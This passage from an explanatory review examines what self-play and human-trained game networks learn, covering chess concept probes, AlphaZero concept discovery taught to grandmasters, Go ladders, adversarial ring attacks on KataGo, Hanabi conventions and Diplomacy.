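In another example, the transformer's preferred move, with a probability of 37%, was a pawn advance that trapped White's rook on b3. When Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn on b2, giving the rook a way out, the probability of the advance fell to 4.8%. The network's estimate of Black's winning chances also fell, even though White had one pawn fewer. This example is more persuasive than the fortress because it shows that the network's choice depends on whether the rook can escape.

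Monroe and Chalmers call this understanding humanlike, which is interesting because the network learned from self-play. But they chose a few striking positions, and they compared the transformer with Stockfish, which differs from it in search and training as well as architecture. A convolutional Leela network might have recognised the fortress too. To show that the architecture made the difference, researchers would have to train a transformer and a convolutional network on the same games and test both on many fortresses and trapped pieces.

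### Can published scores for Maia and Leela be compared?

No one seems to have published a study that ran the same probes on both a Maia network and a Leela network, or that compared the same kind of learned features in the two. Existing results can't be compared directly because their scores are on different scales, even though Tang and colleagues based their probes of Maia-2 on the AlphaZero study.

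For yes-or-no concepts, the AlphaZero study rescaled accuracy on a balanced test set. Tang and colleagues kept the natural, unbalanced mix of positions and used macro F1. An F1 score combines the share of real cases that the probe detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no".

Suppose a probe correctly labels 90% of the positions where a concept is present and 90% of those where it is absent. It would score 0.80 on the AlphaZero scale, however common the concept is. Its macro F1 would be 0.79 if the concept occurred in 10% of the test positions, but only 0.55 if it occurred in 1%, because false positives would far outnumber true positives. Someone who compared 0.80 for one network with 0.55 for another could conclude that they encode the concept very differently, even though the probes are equally accurate.

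Jiao and colleagues did use balanced sets, and their average accuracy of 96% for Maia-2 would be 0.92 on the AlphaZero scale. That average still can't be compared with AlphaZero's scores, because it covers a different list of concepts and comes from probes on averaged activations.

Comparing learned features may be quicker. Lin and colleagues trained their Leela transcoders on human games from Lichess, and Monroe and colleagues did the same for Maia-3. Both networks have separate activations for each square, so researchers could run both sets of transcoders on the same positions and match features that activate on the same squares. Unmatched features would be candidates for a real difference between the networks. Some would be unmatched for other reasons, such as one transcoder splitting a concept into several narrower features, or Maia-3 computing the concept outside the two layers that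 its transcoder covers.

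## Concepts that appear under only one kind of training

Researchers found many human concepts in AlphaZero, but a self-play network might also have concepts that no person has named. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to extract such concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

### Searching without labels

The version published in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, represents a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations that helps explain why the program chooses one plan over another. In one position, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the black king, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board.

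AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play from such a position, as well as weaker lines that it rejects. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the activations at the same point in a rejected one. The team looked for the vector $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

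The concept must therefore be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as in the rejected one. Minimising the L1 norm keeps most entries of $v$ at zero, as it does for probes. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version must exclude it. If a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The team ignored pairs of lines with similar search ratings, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

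The positions came from AlphaZero's own games and included only those where two versions of the network, 75 Elo apart, disagreed about the best move. This steered the search towards concepts AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Two filters

Many of the resulting vectors represent familiar ideas or fit only a single position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each one, they collected positions that exemplify it. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher's top move in less than 20% of those positions. They trained the student to match the teacher's policy on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

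After 50 passes through a small set of positions, the students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. They also improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they had this advantage even when tested on random positions, so the concept positions seem to be good training material in general, and only part of the gain comes from the particular concept.

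The other filter measures novelty. The team ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero, and used singular value decomposition to find a set of perpendicular directions that describes each collection of activations. The novelty of a concept $v$ is

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

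The $u_i^h$ are directions from the human games, the $u_i^a$ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and $k$ is the number of directions used from each. The coefficients $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the ones that rebuild $v$ most accurately. In an invented example, the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.22, so the novelty is 0.08. This means that the directions from AlphaZero's games represent the concept better. The team kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every $k$ they tried.

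The teaching stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000.

### The grandmasters' scores

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each attempted puzzles without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

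| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats to e3. In the line that follows, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which would normally be a bad trade. Here White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves the black king vulnerable, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

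All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence that they learned these specific concepts is fairly weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation and scores change by whole numbers, this pattern of gains and losses gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be larger than expected by chance, but the estimate would be much less precise.

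The grandmasters may also have learned the more general lesson that the answers in this study tended to be counterintuitive. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think players at this level already look for unusual moves. A second group who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped settle whether this happened, as the random positions did for the student networks.

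### Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero

The novelty test compares AlphaZero's activations on its own games with its activations on grandmaster games, so it doesn't measure what people know. A positive score means that the activations from AlphaZero's games capture a concept's direction more fully than those from grandmaster games. The test doesn't include a network trained on human games, so it can't show that such a network would lack the concept.

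The same limit applies to a measurement the team used to decide which layers to search. They used 17,184 positions to calculate the rank of each collection of activations, which is the number of independent directions it contains.

| Part of AlphaZero | Rank on grandmaster games | Rank on AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 (end of the main network) | 7,857 | 8,269 |
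| Layer 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 |

AlphaZero's games produce a rank about 5% higher than human games in layer 19 and 3% higher in the policy layer, even though the input ranks are almost equal. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts absent from human games. But nearly equal input ranks don't show that the positions are equally varied, because two sets of games can have pieces on the same squares in very different combinations.

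AlphaZero trained on its own games and not on human ones, so it may simply represent familiar kinds of positions in more detail. The same test on a network trained on human moves would help check this. If that network's activations also had a higher rank on AlphaZero's games, the positions themselves would be the likely cause. A higher rank on human games would make familiarity a better explanation.

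Researchers can't repeat the full study on AlphaZero because DeepMind keeps its code and games private. But the team published the puzzles it gave the grandmasters, so anyone could run them through Maia-3 and a Leela network. If Maia-3 missed the solutions, it would be useful to retrain only its output layer. Success on new puzzles would then suggest that its activations already contained the information needed to solve them, as Maia-2's activations did for the concepts that Jiao and colleagues studied.

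Even the grandmasters missed three-quarters of the moves at first, so plans like these are probably rare in human games, and a network trained on those games would gain little by representing them.

On the other hand, the grandmasters improved after seeing only four examples of each concept, which suggests that the concepts overlapped with what they already knew. In the bishop puzzle, provoking a weak pawn and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, and the new part is combining them in that position. Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. For instance, it puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

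If that conjecture is right, a network trained on human games might encode every element of AlphaZero's plan and still give the plan's first move a low probability, as with the Greek gift.

### Ladders in AlphaGo Zero

Self-play can also be slow to produce concepts that people find easy, such as the ladder in Go. A ladder begins when one player threatens to capture a stone on the next move. The defender adds a stone to escape, the attacker threatens the group from the other side, and this repeats in a zigzag across the board. The attacker captures the group when it reaches the edge, unless one of the defender's stones already stands in the path, in which case the group can connect to it and escape.

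Silver and colleagues tracked when AlphaGo Zero learned various Go concepts. After three hours of training, its play focused on capturing stones, much like a human beginner's. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of life and death (whether a group can avoid capture), influence and territory. It learned ladders only much later, though they are among the first things people learn.

One possible reason is that a partial understanding of ladders is of little use. In a 2017 discussion on the Computer-go mailing list, a contributor pointed out that a program can learn life and death by moving from simple cases to harder ones, but can't learn ladders gradually in this way. Another, Brian Sheppard, wondered whether the cause was how the network represents the board. Convolutional networks are well suited to patterns among nearby stones, but a stone on the far side of the board can decide a ladder.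 Neither contributor tested these informal suggestions.

People can avoid the problem because a teacher can state the rule and a beginner can follow the zigzag by hand. A network trained on human games gets only the moves, and those games rarely include failed ladders played out to the end, since competent players stop once they realise a ladder won't work. In Tomlin and colleagues' comparison, ladders were also harder to detect in the network trained on human moves. That AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late is therefore poor evidence that human games teach them better.

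Developers can also supply the concept directly. KataGo, a Go program that learns by self-play, receives an input that marks stones an opponent could capture in a ladder, so probing it for ladders would reveal little about what self-play had taught it.

### Circular groups that Go programs misjudge

AlphaGo Zero eventually learned ladders, but much stronger programs still have another weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo. The opponent learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and, when searching, used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

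The adversary first found a trick that made KataGo end the game too early. Once the team had blocked this trick, a new adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which it then captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring.

Apart from its attack, this adversary plays so badly that even ordinary amateurs beat it. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from its games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

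KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, a new KataGo network using a small amount of search won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began winning again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports new ring attacks against two later networks, one of which had trained on examples of the previous attacks.

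| KataGo network | Positions searched per move | Adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | None | Original | 100% |
| Before the repair | 4,096 | Original | 97.3% |
| Before the repair | 10 million | Original | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | Retrained | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | New | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | New | 56% |

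The figures for 10 million and 100,000 positions are imprecise because they come from only 50 and 40 games, respectively. The table shows that KataGo still couldn't judge rings reliably after either repair. The new attacks used larger or differently shaped rings that a person could easily handle. Each repaired network was tested against a different adversary, so the results don't measure how much safer each one had become.

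Self-play probably left this gap because both sides had the same blind spot. If neither side tries to capture a ring, the results of the games never correct a wrong forecast about its safety. Idealised self-play settles on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo had not reached one after years of training.

KataGo may encode the difference between a ring and a broken ring. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the group formed a ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25 but differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. Breaking the ring and the repair training changed those parts in similar ways. The old network therefore responded differently to the two positions but still misjudged the ring. The fault may lie in how it uses this information, but a few positions and some correlated changes don't establish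 that.

Without retraining, the adversary trained against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people using the same strategy have beaten both programs. All three programs learned by self-play, but a network trained on human games might misjudge rings too. People can count a ring's liberties even if they have never seen one. A network that copies their moves can learn to do so only if their games contain enough examples that require it, and large rings are presumably rare in those games too.

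Pairs of positions like those Wang and colleagues used would make a good test. Researchers could give them to a human-trained Go network and a self-play network of the same design, then check whether each network's forecast changes correctly when a stone breaks the ring. The human-trained network might well fail for a different reason, though, because it is usually weaker at judging captures of any kind.

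### Private conventions in Hanabi

Self-play can produce knowledge useful only to partners who trained together. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five stacks of cards in order, one for each colour, for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on others' hints about colour and rank.

Two programs trained together can give these hints private meanings. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), hinting "blue" tells a partner to play the first card from the left. The rules of Hanabi don't favor "blue" over "red" for this purpose, and a partner from a different training run won't have learned what the hint means.

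*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) measured how much such codes lower scores when separately trained programs play together. A strong self-play program averaged 23.99 points when paired with itself, but 20.99 when paired with programs that differed only in their random starting weights. The three-point loss therefore came from differences that arose by chance.

The same study tested an alternative called Other-Play, which trains programs to avoid conventions that a stranger couldn't work out. The Other-Play program averaged 15.75 points with human partners, significantly more than the self-play program did, but far less than a self-play program scores with a copy of itself.

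The cause is easy to see in a much smaller version of Hanabi, used in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023). Only one player knows which hand was dealt and has to signal it to the others by choosing between actions. Either action can stand for either hand, so there are two equally good codes. Across 30 training runs with different starting points, self-play sometimes settled on one code and sometimes on the other, and players with different codes misunderstood each other.

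Conventions like these are perhaps the clearest candidates for concepts that depend on how a network was trained. After a blue hint, a self-play network would benefit from representing "my partner wants me to play my first card", while a network trained on human games would benefit from representing what people usually mean by that hint. A probe could show how each network represents a hint, but the scores can't. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a challenge whose stand-ins for human players were trained on games from a public Hanabi website, so human-trained programs already exist to compare with self-play ones.

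### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game about conquering territory in which all players reveal their moves at the same time. The full game has seven players, who can support or betray one another. In the no-press version, players can't send messages, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, a program that learns Diplomacy without human games. Its training resembles AlphaZero's, but tree search doesn't suit games with simultaneous moves, so DORA uses an algorithm for finding an equilibrium instead. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

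DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, its results depended on the other players. A single program trained on human data lost badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA did no better than average against six programs trained on human data. DORA had learned to play in a way that works well among its own copies and differs radically from how people play.

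The number of players matters less than whether a player's success depends on others behaving in a particular way. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, but in seven-player Diplomacy, a plan that relies on a neighbour's support fails if the neighbour doesn't recognise the plan.

### Why chess is different

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which anything one side gains, the other loses. A private code would be useless because neither player benefits from helping the other understand it. Let $u(x,y)$ be a player's expected score with strategy $x$ against an opponent's strategy $y$. The best strategy in the worst case, $x^*$, satisfies

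$$\min_y u(x^*, y) = \max_x \min_y u(x, y)$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, this guaranteed score is also what the player gets when both sides play perfectly. A player who has learned $x^*$ from self-play can therefore do at least as well against a stranger. There is no such guarantee in Hanabi, because a strategy that is perfect with one partner can fail completely with another.

Separate training runs in chess can produce different playing habits. Two of the four AlphaZero runs came to prefer one reply to the Ruy Lopez and two came to prefer another, much as the 30 runs of small-scale Hanabi split between two codes. In chess, the split does little harm if the two replies are about equally good, because neither depends on the opponent having made the same choice.

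The guarantee applies only to perfect play, and KataGo's losses show that a superhuman program can still be far from perfect. Self-play in chess could therefore leave blind spots that a network trained on human games doesn't have, even though self-play doesn't reward creating private codes.
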